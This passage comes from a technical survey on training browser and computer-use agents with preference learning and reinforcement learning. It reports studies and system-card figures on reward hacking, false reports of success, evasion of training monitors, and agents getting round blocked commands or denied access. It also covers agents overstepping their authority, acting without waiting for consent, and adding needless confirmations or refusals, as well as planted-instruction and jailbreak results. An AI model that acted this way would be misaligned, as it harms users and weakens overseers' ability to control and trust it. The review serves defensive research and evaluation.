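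The replay filter can remove examples that protect a guardrail just as the agent is starting to forget it. Suppose a developer stores examples of the agent asking for confirmation. The filter removes them once the agent's probability of asking drops below 0.5. Examples that protect a guardrail should therefore bypass the filter.

Qi and colleagues also compared types of failure and found that agents trained by imitation overused actions such as "Scroll Down" and got caught in loops. The WebRL agent got stuck less often and had the lowest rate of stopping on the wrong page. Reinforcement learning alone can thus reduce degenerate actions when they lower the chance of reward, but unauthorised changes often don't lower it.

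### Penalties that the agent cannot earn from

A developer can also penalise particular faults in the reward. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, did this for agents that write code and use a command-line terminal, not a browser. They combined three signals:

- α is 1 if the whole attempt succeeds and −1 if it fails.
- β, which here has nothing to do with the KL penalty, is 1 if a stage of the work meets its goal and −1 if not.
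- γ is −1 for a step that breaks a fixed rule, for example by repeating a command or running one that does nothing, and 0 otherwise.

A language model judges some of the stage goals, so an agent might pass a stage by taking steps that only look diligent, such as running the same test several times. The γ signal is never positive, which guards against this because an agent cannot collect reward by taking steps that satisfy the rule.

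A step's basic reward is α + 0.5β in a successful attempt and α + 0.2β in a failed one. If the step breaks a rule, its reward becomes −1 or the basic reward, whichever is lower. For example, the reward for repeating a command in a successful attempt drops from 1.5 to −1 if the command's stage met its goal. The penalty also gives a training signal when every attempt in a group succeeds, a case in which ordinary GRPO gives none.

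The penalty also has gaps. In a failed attempt whose stage also failed, the basic reward is already −1.2, so repeating a command adds no further penalty. The researchers applied the stage and step signals only to groups in which either none or at least 75% of the attempts succeeded. For the other groups, they used α alone.

Even so, in 30-step training runs on software tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 56.0% of the test problems with the penalty, compared with 49.4% without it and 44.0% before training. Without the penalty, repeated commands rose 66.8% above the untrained model's level, while the full method almost eliminated them. Researchers rarely measure both success and the bad action itself, as they did here.

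A browser version could penalise empty turns and repeated clicks on an unchanged page, but it would need to allow a retry after a pause. The developer should also watch for early stops, because an agent that gives up has fewer chances to incur a penalty.

### Using preferences to repair a reward

Fixed penalties cover only faults that someone anticipated. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, instead use preferences to find what is wrong with an existing reward. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), keeps the developer's reward and adds a learned correction g:

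corrected reward = original reward + g

The method trains an agent on the current reward, then pairs its attempts with attempts by a reference policy. An annotator marks the better attempt in each pair, the method uses these labels to learn a correction to the reward, and the cycle repeats. The comparison exposes reward hacking because the trained agent exploits flaws in the reward, while the reference policy, which was not trained on that reward, generally does not.

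Suppose the original reward gives 1 to any attempt that ends with a report of success. One agent falsely reports that the address is saved and gets 1. The reference agent honestly reports that the server is down and gets 0. A reviewer prefers the honest attempt, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives that preference a probability of only 27% under these rewards.

An ordinary preference loss could correct this by lowering the false report's reward by 3 or by raising the honest report's reward by 3. Either change gives the reviewer's choice a probability of 88%. But with the second, reporting a server failure would earn a reward of 3 and a true success only 1, so the agent would learn to give up.

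PBRR's loss therefore has two extra terms. The first keeps the correction near zero for both attempts when the original reward ranks them correctly. The second applies when the ranking is wrong, and keeps the correction near zero for the preferred attempt, which pushes the change onto the rejected one. Both terms shrink over the iterations, in case the original reward was too low somewhere.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, and in a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. In the grid world, the original reward counts tomatoes that look watered, and visiting one square makes them all look watered. Within the preference budgets tested, PBRR matched or beat every alternative in all four settings, including learning a reward from scratch. Replacing PBRR's loss with the ordinary one made results worse and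 less stable in every setting.

One alternative to PBRR kept the original reward and penalised the agent for visiting different states than the reference policy did. Laidlaw and colleagues had earlier found that this penalty often works better than penalising differences in action probabilities. PBRR outperformed this method, and it worked even with a randomly initialised reference policy.

The method has not been tested on web agents. The experiments used no language models, and the preferences came from the simulators' true rewards instead of people. A person who sees only a "Saved" message may prefer the false report, so reviewers would need access to the stored data. Each round also requires more reinforcement learning, which is slow in a browser. In the insulin simulation, performance eventually declined when training on the repaired reward ran longer than it had during the repair process.

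### Penalising detected reward hacking

Another option is to run a monitor during training and penalise any attempt it flags as reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with a small language model on coding, medical chat and biography writing, none of which involved a browser.

Simple penalties gave only partial protection, because the model could learn to hack in ways that the monitor missed. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work during training, which depended more on whether its mistakes followed a pattern the model could learn. Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed hacking more strongly but were also more likely to teach the model to evade detection. Including easier problems reduced hacking, probably because honest work then earned more reward.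 Interventions based on these findings did better than the simple ones, though not equally well in every case.

The rate of flagged attempts can fall because the agent has stopped hacking or because the monitor no longer detects the hacks. To tell which, a developer needs a second check that is not used in the reward. For a web agent, the best candidate is a comparison of the site's stored data with the user's request, supplemented by people who read a random sample of attempts.

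### A build order

The evidence favours using preferences more than once. A reasonable plan is to run preference training before reinforcement learning, build the most important guardrails into the reward, and add a short final round of preference training if new faults appear. This plan is a judgement based on the mechanisms above, since none of these studies tested the full sequence.

Verma's pipeline specifies what each stage may touch and what the agent must achieve before it moves on.

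| Stage | What it may touch | Verma's test for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Recorded attempts | The agent's own output contains valid tool calls |
| Preference training | Recorded attempts and preference pairs | The agent passes more guardrail checks than after imitation |
| Reinforcement learning | A sandboxed copy of the site, or a mock back end | Success in the sandbox rises and entropy does not collapse |
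| Staging | Dry runs with no irreversible actions | One real request runs from start to finish on the software that will serve users |
| Production | The live site, within limits on scope and rate | None, but people confirm risky actions and the software keeps audit logs |

Verma's plan needs a stronger test after reinforcement learning. Verma expects this stage to erode guardrails, yet the agent can move on based on success and entropy alone. The plan's final phase tests safety and success on held-out tasks, but passing that test is not the stated condition for moving on. A developer should repeat the guardrail checks on every saved version during reinforcement learning to see when any decline began.

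The sandbox must also be closed, so that containment doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour. The copy of the shop should use invented accounts, send no real email and take no real payments, and its network should block everything outside the copy. Wong and colleagues mention a recent incident in which agents from an internal OpenAI model, working on a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The simulated user should also answer questions, or the agent will learn that asking never helps.

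After each stage, the developer should measure the success rate and every bad-action rate again, on the same tasks and with the same settings. Some rates deserve particular attention:

| After this stage | Rates to examine first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Malformed actions, loops, invented page content | The agent may copy frequent actions, or learn to predict pages as well as act on them |
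| Preference training | Needless questions, refusals to act, harmful actions that appear in no pair | The pairs may make the agent too cautious or shift probability to unlabelled actions |
| Reinforcement learning | False reports of success, early stops, unconfirmed submissions, unauthorised changes | The reward may favour them or fail to penalise them |
| A final preference round | Failed tasks, needless questions | The agent may lose skills it has just gained |

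Recordings used for imitation training contain both the agent's words and the text of the pages, but training should apply only to the agent's words. Otherwise, Verma warns, the agent learns to invent page content instead of reading it, while the training loss falls normally. The software that excludes page text can fail without raising an error, so Verma advises checking one recording by eye before training begins to confirm which words the agent will be trained on.

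If an agent makes no unauthorised changes in 300 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, because an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of making none. A 1% rate is far too high for irreversible actions, so a clean test justifies proceeding to dry runs but not removing the confirmation step.

When an agent's success rate rises but a guardrail weakens, the developer should first check whether the reward encouraged the violation. If unconfirmed submissions received full reward, for example, the effects of another round of preference training will last only until reinforcement learning resumes. A lasting fix requires correcting the reward, returning to the last version that passed the guardrail checks, and retraining from there. If the reward did not favor the violation and the agent drifted, new preference pairs built from its recent mistakes may be enough.

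## Training agents to stay within what the user authorised

Going beyond what the user authorised usually doesn't change an agent's success rate, so a developer who wants to suppress this behaviour has to train the agent to handle permission, including when to ask for it and what to do without it.

The evidence in this section is about safety, with task success measured to check whether safer agents do worse at their tasks. Many of the figures come from OpenAI, which trained the agents and also ran most of the tests. Academic researchers have run smaller tests on web pages with open models.

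### Four behaviours and their excesses

| Behaviour | Example on the account page | The same habit taken too far |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before a consequential step | Ask whether to redirect an order already on its way | Ask again after the user has agreed |
| Decline a harmful task | Refuse to change the address on a stranger's account | Refuse any request that involves an address |
| Ignore deceptive content | Ignore a banner that asks for the user's card number | Ignore the shop's real warning about the order |
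| Stop when access is missing | Report that the account is locked | Give up because a page loads slowly |

Declining a harmful task differs from the other three behaviours because the user may well have authorised the task. The agent has to follow the developer's rules when deciding whether to decline, whereas the other three behaviours depend on what the particular user wants. The last column matters for the training data because each behaviour needs examples in which the cautious action is wrong.

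### Asking before a consequential step

ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, could operate a browser, run code and read files from the user's connected accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes training it to ask before finalising any action that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. The agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. Two versions of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, scored 90.8% and 92.1%. ChatGPT agent did better on the most serious actions, asking in 100% of cases for financial transactions and changes to sharing permissions, and in 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

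OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the failures the test recorded were not real failures. If the figure were accurate and the lapses independent, an agent doing a job with ten such steps would ask at all ten in only 39% of such jobs.

These early agents learned a single confirmation policy in training. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained the model to follow written policies instead, one from OpenAI for high-risk actions and one that a developer can adapt. Because the model reads these policies in its instructions, OpenAI can correct a bad rule by editing the text, without retraining the model, and a developer can set different rules for a shop and a bank.

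The disadvantage is that an agent may behave much worse without the text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests this with tasks in email, web browsing, project management and other workplace software. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. The figures are the rates of each kind of bad outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier OpenAI model.

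| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaks of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The written policy cut Sol's misaligned outcomes by more than half. Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so most of Astra's advantage must come from something else. The policy did not reduce Astra's leaks of private data, probably because an agent won't ask for permission if it doesn't detect that it is disclosing something.

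OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the choice of pre-training data to the grading of attempts during reinforcement learning, so the model's lower rates cannot be attributed to preference learning. The table also includes only bad outcomes, so an agent that stopped on the first page of every task would score 0%.

Written policies make it quicker to fix an agent's behaviour. OpenAI sells "dots", agents built on Astra that run continuously and act without a new request each time. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the policy and repeated selected tests. The new policy mitigated the problems in those scenarios, including some where the user had told the agent never to ask for confirmation.

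Asking for permission protects the user only if the agent waits for the answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, not ordinary browsing. Astra tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning shows it had recognised the messages as automated. A preference pair that ends when the agent asks would not teach it to wait, so the developer needs a second pair from the next turn, in which the user has not answered and the rejected action is "Confirm".

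### Trained habits and product rules

Some confirmations come from software around the agent. In ChatGPT agent, "Watch Mode" switches on when the agent works in a sensitive place, such as an email or bank account, and pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. OpenAI also blocked some websites and restricted what the agent could do over the network from its command line. OpenAI's safety report on a later version of Operator lists the agent's own requests for confirmation alongside Watch Mode and a monitor that pauses the agent when a screenshot looks suspicious.

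Training makes an agent more likely to stay within what the user authorised, but a strange page can make it less likely to do so. A rule built into the product applies whenever its condition is met, whatever the agent was about to do, but that condition must be one that software can recognise. For example, a rule can pause the agent on every banking site, but it can't check whether the user agreed to redirect a particular order. Developers therefore need rules for the few actions that always require consent, and training for actions where consent depends on the user's request.

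Training also affects whether an agent respects the rules. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a second model reviews certain risky commands and can block them. OpenAI tested what agents do after a block. Sol tried to get round it in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command, while Astra never tried. OpenAI wrote the test after Astra's training finished, so Astra could not have trained on it.

A developer should measure the trained habit with the product rules switched off, as OpenAI does in this test. Suppose a new version of the address agent asks for confirmation before redirecting an order 60% of the time, down from 95%. If a rule forces a confirmation on that page, users won't notice the decline until the shop redesigns the page and the rule no longer matches it.

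### Declining harmful tasks

ChatGPT agent refused 98.5% of tasks that invaded someone's privacy and 97.0% of prohibited financial tasks such as gambling. It refused 89.0% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, which was worse than the two Operator versions (92% and 98%). A newer agent may not refuse everything an older one did, so the developer has to repeat these tests for every release.

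Refusal is also a crude safeguard. In its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI argues that training models to refuse works well for openly malicious requests but is brittle when a prompt obscures its purpose. It has moved towards training models to give "safe completions", which offer whatever help they safely can. A web agent asked to transfer money could, for example, find the right page and leave the transfer to the user.

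The test has to cover what the agent does as well as what it says. An agent could carry out a harmful task and then apologise, and a judge that read only the closing message might record a refusal. OpenAI's tests of Astra on harmful agent tasks therefore grade its actions as well as its final response.

### Planted instructions

Instructions planted on a web page can mislead an agent. ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant planted instructions in 95% of tests with its visual browser, compared with 82% and 89% for two versions of Operator. But it resisted 67% of attacks that told it to fetch private data and send it out, compared with 75% for the better Operator version.

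Astra resisted planted instructions much better than Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tested both with 1,810 planted instructions from its public contests, covering coding, computer-use and other tool-use tasks. When an attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

OpenAI also gave the models a browsing task with no internet connection but with a simulated message board. Earlier posts on the board urged the reader to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs. Astra wrote to the board in 27% of runs but followed none of the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke misbehaviour, so Sol's rate is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary browsing.

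### Deceptive buttons

Other pages are designed to mislead, with fake download buttons, disguised advertisements or pop-ups that look like the next step of the task. On these pages the agent has to work out which of two plausible buttons the user would want it to click, rather than recognise an instruction and ignore it.

In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built a defence called DUDE for this problem. They left the agent unchanged and trained a separate evaluator, which uses the screenshot, the task and the click's position to classify each proposed click as legitimate, ineffective or deceptive. DUDE blocks any click not classified as legitimate, and the agent has to try something else.

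The evaluator learned by reinforcement learning, and its reward depends on its stated confidence γ, a number between 0 and 1:

- A correct verdict earns γ.
- A wrong verdict costs α × ω × γ.

The severity ω is 1 for blocking a legitimate click and 10 for approving a deceptive one. The factor α reduces the penalty when the click lies near the edge of a button. With α = 1 and a confidence of 0.8, a correct verdict scores 0.8, blocking a legitimate click scores −0.8 and approving a deceptive one scores −8. If a click must be either legitimate or deceptive, and the evaluator is equally confident in both verdicts, blocking has the higher expected reward once the chance of deception exceeds 2/13, or about 15%.

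This asymmetry accounted for most of the reward's effect. When the researchers removed the severity weights, the evaluator passed 27.53% of deceptive clicks as legitimate, up from 9.75%.

They then tested three agents on 200 tasks, with either a small evaluator (Qwen, 2 billion parameters) or a larger one (UI-TARS, 7 billion).

| Agent | Evaluator | Tasks completed | Tasks lost to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
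| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | None | 43.5% | 23.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Small | 35.5% | 0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Larger | 58.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Larger | 63.5% | 0.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | None | 9.5% | 4.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Larger | 60.5% | 1.5% |

The evidence is clearest for the first agent, because deceptive pages often misled it. The larger evaluator nearly eliminated those failures and raised task success. The smaller one eliminated them, but with it the agent failed 16 of the 87 tasks it had completed without an evaluator.

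The other two agents rarely fell for a deception because most of their clicks landed on nothing useful. Their large gains in success came mainly from being told that a click was wrong and trying again. As Zhang and colleagues note, this is a second benefit of the method, but it has little to do with deception.

The tests used static screenshots instead of working websites. The paper also gives a limit of three steps per task but reports averages as high as 28.7 steps without DUDE, so it is unclear how many steps the agents were allowed. DUDE blocks bad clicks but doesn't train the underlying agent to stop proposing them. A developer could, however, pair each blocked click with the one that eventually passed and train the agent on those pairs.

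### Stopping when access is missing

An agent that meets a barrier may look for a way round it. For example, if a shopping site locks the account page, the agent might try an old link that bypasses the lock. This persistence is useful when a button is merely broken, and ordinary reinforcement learning encourages it because the agent gets no reward for stopping.

OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces, starting each run just after the agent had hit a barrier such as an "access denied" error or a content restriction. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI switched off the safeguards that might have stopped the agents, but Astra's rate is still high for a model that did so well on the other tests. A likely reason is that it is not always clear from the barrier what is forbidden. When a blocked command in Codex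 came with an explicit instruction not to try anything similar, Astra complied every time.

Permission can also be withdrawn during a task. OpenAI explicitly changed a dot's permissions partway through 17 test episodes, and the agent adapted correctly in all of them. It passed 45 of the full set of 49 episodes, which included less explicit changes of scope.

Long sequences of tasks caused more problems. OpenAI gave dots an initial task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, and often changed what the agent was allowed to do without announcing it. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. For the address agent, the equivalent mistake would be to redirect next month's order because the user agreed to redirect this one. Preference pairs from single tasks cannot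 teach the agent that consent expires, so the saved history has to include the earlier task and the consent given for it.

### Whether safety training in chat reaches the browser

Developers have far more safety data for conversations than for web tasks, but safety training on conversations does not reliably carry over to agents. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, found that models which refused harmful requests in chat often attempted them when operating a browser. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models still misbehaved in agentic tasks after chat-style safety training.

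Training a model to browse can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained three open models to imitate demonstrations of harmless web tasks from the WebRL project. They measured success on ordinary tasks using the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, and safety using 63 harmful tasks from their own test, WebDojo. The table converts their percentages for harmful tasks into counts.

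| Model | Ordinary success, before and after | Harmful tasks completed, before and after | Harmful tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 15 → 39 | 20 → 5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 17 → 34 | 2 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 9 → 36 | 2 → 8 |

All three models completed at least twice as many harmful tasks after training. Hahm and colleagues describe this as a loss of safety in every model, but in the web tests only Llama refused less, as the other two had hardly refused anything before training. Qwen originally completed 9 harmful tasks, refused 2, and either failed at the remaining 52 or did nothing useful. Training probably made it better at tasks of every kind, including harmful ones. The result is equally bad for a user, but training needs to preserve Llama's refusals, while the other two models still need to learn to refuse.

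A plausible explanation for Llama's case is that training on the recordings made the opening words of its refusals improbable. Before training, every one of its refusals on WebDojo began with "I cannot". Afterwards, it had learned to begin each response with words that carry out the task.

The researchers' remedy, PING, sets those opening words and requires no further training of the agent. A language model generates candidate sentences to place at the start of every response, five in each of 20 rounds. Each sentence is scored by how often the agent then completes harmless tasks and refuses harmful ones, and PING uses the sentence with the highest combined score. In the web tests, PING raised refusals by an average of 68.3 percentage points and lowered success on harmless tasks by 1.8 points. Llama refused 79.4% of harmful tasks when the sentence was placed at the start of its response, compared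 with 14.3% when a sentence optimised the same way was added to the end of the user's request.

These were small models, and the newest systems have had a different kind of safety training. OpenAI trains Astra on examples of good judgement in both conversation and agent settings, and reports that Astra recognises harmful agent tasks better than Sol does. This suggests that training directly in agent settings can narrow the gap, but because Astra had both kinds of training, it does not show that chat training alone would now be enough.

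### The cost of too much caution

The simplest way to restore refusals is to begin every response with "I can't". When Hahm and colleagues did this with the trained Llama agent, it refused all the harmful tasks, but its success on ordinary tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. PING's longer search avoided most of this loss because it scored the agent on harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

Needless questions are a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which it found in GPT-5.1, and groups it with other deceptive behaviours such as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". A needless question seldom misleads anybody, but it can make an agent look diligent while the work remains undone, and a reward for asking would encourage this.

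An agent that asked before every click would score 100% on OpenAI's confirmation test for ChatGPT agent, so a developer also has to count needless questions on tasks the user has already consented to.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the address agent is about to take 1,000 consequential actions over a month, and for each one it estimates the chance that the user would object. The estimates fall into three groups and are accurate:

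- 900 routine actions, each with a 0.1% chance of an objection, so 0.9 wrong actions in all
- 80 uncertain actions at 5%, so 4 wrong actions
- 20 doubtful actions at 40%, so 8 wrong actions

If users always answer correctly, the threshold for asking has these effects:

| The agent asks when the chance exceeds | Questions | Wrong actions prevented | Wrong actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 12.9 |
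| 20% | 20 | 8 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 12 | 0.9 |
| Always asks | 1,000 | 12.9 | 0 |

The first 20 questions prevent one wrong action for every 2.5 questions. The next 80 prevent one for every 20, and the last 900 prevent one for every 1,000. In general, asking is worthwhile when

chance of an objection × cost of the wrong action > cost of the question

If redirecting an order by mistake is as bad as asking 50 needless questions, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2%. If closing an account by mistake is as bad as 10,000 needless questions, the threshold falls to 0.01%, which in practice means asking every time. A single threshold for all actions would make the agent ask too often about orders or too rarely about closing accounts, which is a good reason for a policy that names particular kinds of action.

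Past some point, asking users more questions makes them less safe, because they do not always read what they approve. Suppose they catch 95% of the wrong actions when the agent asks 100 times a month, but only half when it asks 1,000 times. If 12 of the 100 requests and about 13 of the 1,000 are for wrong actions, users prevent 11.4 wrong actions a month in the first case and about 6.5 in the second.

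The agent's estimates may also be wrong. An agent that puts the chance of an objection at 0.1% when it is really 40% will not ask at either threshold. For irreversible actions, a product rule that doesn't depend on the estimate is safer.

### Penalising overreach during reinforcement learning

An agent trained to ask for permission will not keep doing so if later reinforcement learning rewards it for going ahead without asking. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidance on this stage of training in response to the year's security incidents. According to The Indian Express, the guidance covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.

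The alignment advice is that developers should use both AI agents and people to find training tasks that reward cheating, and should adjust the graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which work stops. For monitoring, OpenAI recommends a live system that catches as many bad actions as possible, alerts a person and can pause the run automatically. Such a monitor will raise many false alarms, so it is better suited to alerting a person than to setting the agent's reward.

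The guidance applies only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment, and OpenAI expects to revise it. It describes one developer's practices, so the best evidence for it comes from OpenAI's own models. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they arose in Astra's training, then tested whether the training carried over to an unfamiliar situation. The test used extremely hard cybersecurity problems, with an easier answer planted on a system outside the assigned task. OpenAI had not built any training environment to imitate this test. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the outside system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. This result is evidence for the penalties, but it does not prove that they caused the difference, because the two models differ in many other ways and the test covers only two planted systems.

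The guidance recommends that automated graders not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Suppose the address agent writes "the user probably won't mind if I redirect the order" and then redirects it. A grader that read this and deducted reward could teach the agent to stop writing such sentences while still redirecting orders. If the grader sees only the changed order, the agent can avoid the penalty only by leaving the order alone or hiding the change, and checking the shop's stored data makes hiding difficult. A monitor can then still use the reasoning to find overreach that the grader missed.

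## What still goes wrong after training

Commercial agents still take harmful actions that nobody asked for, even after safety training. Researchers have provoked such actions with ordinary requests, and in 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had exceeded their authorization on government websites. These failures are evidence of flaws in the training as a whole, but they can't be attributed to preference learning in particular because developers seldom disclose how much of a model's safety training used preference pairs.

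Most controlled tests of harm involve agents that operate a whole desktop computer. The evidence on unfamiliar sites comes from browser agents and concerns task success.

### Severe harms from ordinary requests

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for harms that arise when the user's request is harmless and nobody has planted instructions on the screen. In one example, the user asks for a new account with limited access to a computer. While setting it up, the agent turns on password logins for the whole system, which makes every account easier to attack.

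An action counted as harm only if it exposed private information, damaged data or settings, or cut off access to them. It also had to be part of a deliberate plan, which the researchers inferred from the agent's written reasoning when there was any. Deleting a file because a click missed "Save" therefore does not count, even though the user loses the file.

The researchers started with 66 desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. A language model slightly reworded each request, while other models checked that the result was still realistic and harmless. If the agent behaved safely, the software revised the wording and tried again, up to ten times.

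| Agent | Harm in system tasks | Harm in tasks across several applications | High or critical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% | 9–10% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% | 9–13% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% | 15% |

Each figure is the share of starting requests for which the search eventually found a harm. For Haiku and Operator, the table includes only tasks that caused no harm in their original wording. Opus ran on a smaller sample without that filter, so its higher figures do not show that it is less safe.

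These figures don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because the search stopped only when it succeeded or ran out of tries. An agent with a 12% chance of causing harm on each of ten independent tries would also produce a figure of about 72%. The automatic judge also made some mistakes. In the samples they checked, people confirmed 79.5% of the harms it reported and 98% of its safe verdicts.

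Other models share these weaknesses. Jones and colleagues gave 117 requests that people had confirmed as causing harm three times to each of seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the requests caused harm at least once. The two most resistant agents were open models that match or beat Operator on OSWorld's ordinary tasks, so a capable agent is not necessarily unsafe.

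Many of the harms occurred when a user made a vague request to tidy something up and the agent deleted too much. If a user asks the shopping agent to "clean up my addresses", it may delete one that the user still needs. Jones and colleagues conclude that agents do not reliably preserve data or keep their changes narrow unless the user tells them to. A developer could use this finding to write preference pairs in which the chosen action is to list the addresses and ask which to remove, and the rejected action is to delete an address immediately.

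### Blind goal-directedness

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, use the term "blind goal-directedness" for an agent's tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. They wrote 90 desktop tasks, 30 for each of three patterns:

- The request is harmless but the context is not. For example, the user asks the agent to share meeting notes with colleagues, and the file also contains private notes.
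- The request is ambiguous. An agent filling in a tax form might invent a disability to lower the bill.
- The request is contradictory or impossible. Asked for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, agents kept scrolling.

A language model judged whether each of nine agents planned an undesired action and whether the agent carried the plan out. The last column below shows the figure for carrying out the plan divided by the figure for planning.

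| Model | Planned an undesired action | Carried it out | Share of plans carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 53% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 61% |
| Average of all nine | 80.8% | 41.3% | 51% |

Llama completed the fewest undesired actions, but only because it was bad at carrying out plans. A developer who counts only completed harms could mistake this for safety, and would then see harm rise as the agent became more capable.

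The averages overstate how often agents behave this way in normal use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the study shows that safety training had not taught these models to stop and question a request.

Telling the agents to consider safety and context, or to pause and reflect before acting, reduced the behaviour but left a substantial risk. In some runs the agent reasoned only about how to do the task and never considered whether it should. In others, it justified a harmful step by saying the user had requested it. Sometimes its actions did not match its reasoning, which is a good reason to check each action before it runs, as DeAction does.

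Models trained specifically for computer use did better than general-purpose ones such as GPT-4.1, which planned an undesired action in 84.4% of tasks. This fault can therefore appear without such training. The better results may not be due to the training, because the models came from different companies and differ in many other ways.

### Completing a task within the rules

A test that scores only task completion will pass an agent that broke a rule along the way. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) measures "completion under policy", which counts a task as complete only if the agent also obeyed every applicable rule. The benchmark has 375 office tasks on websites and 3,057 policies, such as getting the user's consent or staying within a given area of the site.

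The review *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports that agents completed up to 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy, so more than 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. Occasional lapses could produce this figure. The tasks have about eight policies each, and an agent that obeyed each policy 94% of the time would break at least one in 39% of its attempts, if the lapses were independent. This also fits the finding in *ST-WebAgentBench* that the share of tasks completed without a violation fell from 18.2% to 7.1% as the number of active policies rose beyond five.

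Those results come from three agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but the benchmark is still in use. According to *SkillHarness* (2026), the benchmark uses fixed rules to check the final page for success and every recorded action for violations. This can catch an agent that opens a private document without changing anything.

Newer tests show the same gap between completing tasks and behaving well. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) measured both on the same errands, some of which contained a trap that could lead the agent to do something the user had not agreed to. Base models completed 50% to 64% of the errands and kept the user's trust in 59% to 75% of the runs with traps. An assistant called Fo, which surrounds its model with instructions and checks, completed 71% and kept the user's trust in 94%. Much of the safety in that comparison came from those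 instructions and checks, which did not visibly reduce the share of errands completed.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents that use the tools of a customer database, not a website. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the models avoided the forbidden actions 84.8% to 95.2% of the time. The most compliant model ranked only 14th in overall success, so a developer cannot infer compliance from overall success, or the reverse.

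Some violations don't stop the agent from completing its task. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) includes shops that slip an extra item into the cart or raise the price before checkout. An agent that pays anyway has completed the purchase, so it passes a test that checks only for completion.

An agent can also avoid a violation through incompetence. *Harness Matters* (2026), the newest of these web benchmarks, pairs each attack with a harmless task that needs the same skills. If an agent avoids the harmful action but also fails the harmless task, the benchmark counts the result as a lack of capability, not a successful defence. For example, if an agent avoids harm in 80 of 100 attacks but fails the paired task in 50 of those 80, only 30 results are evidence of restraint.

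### Unfamiliar websites

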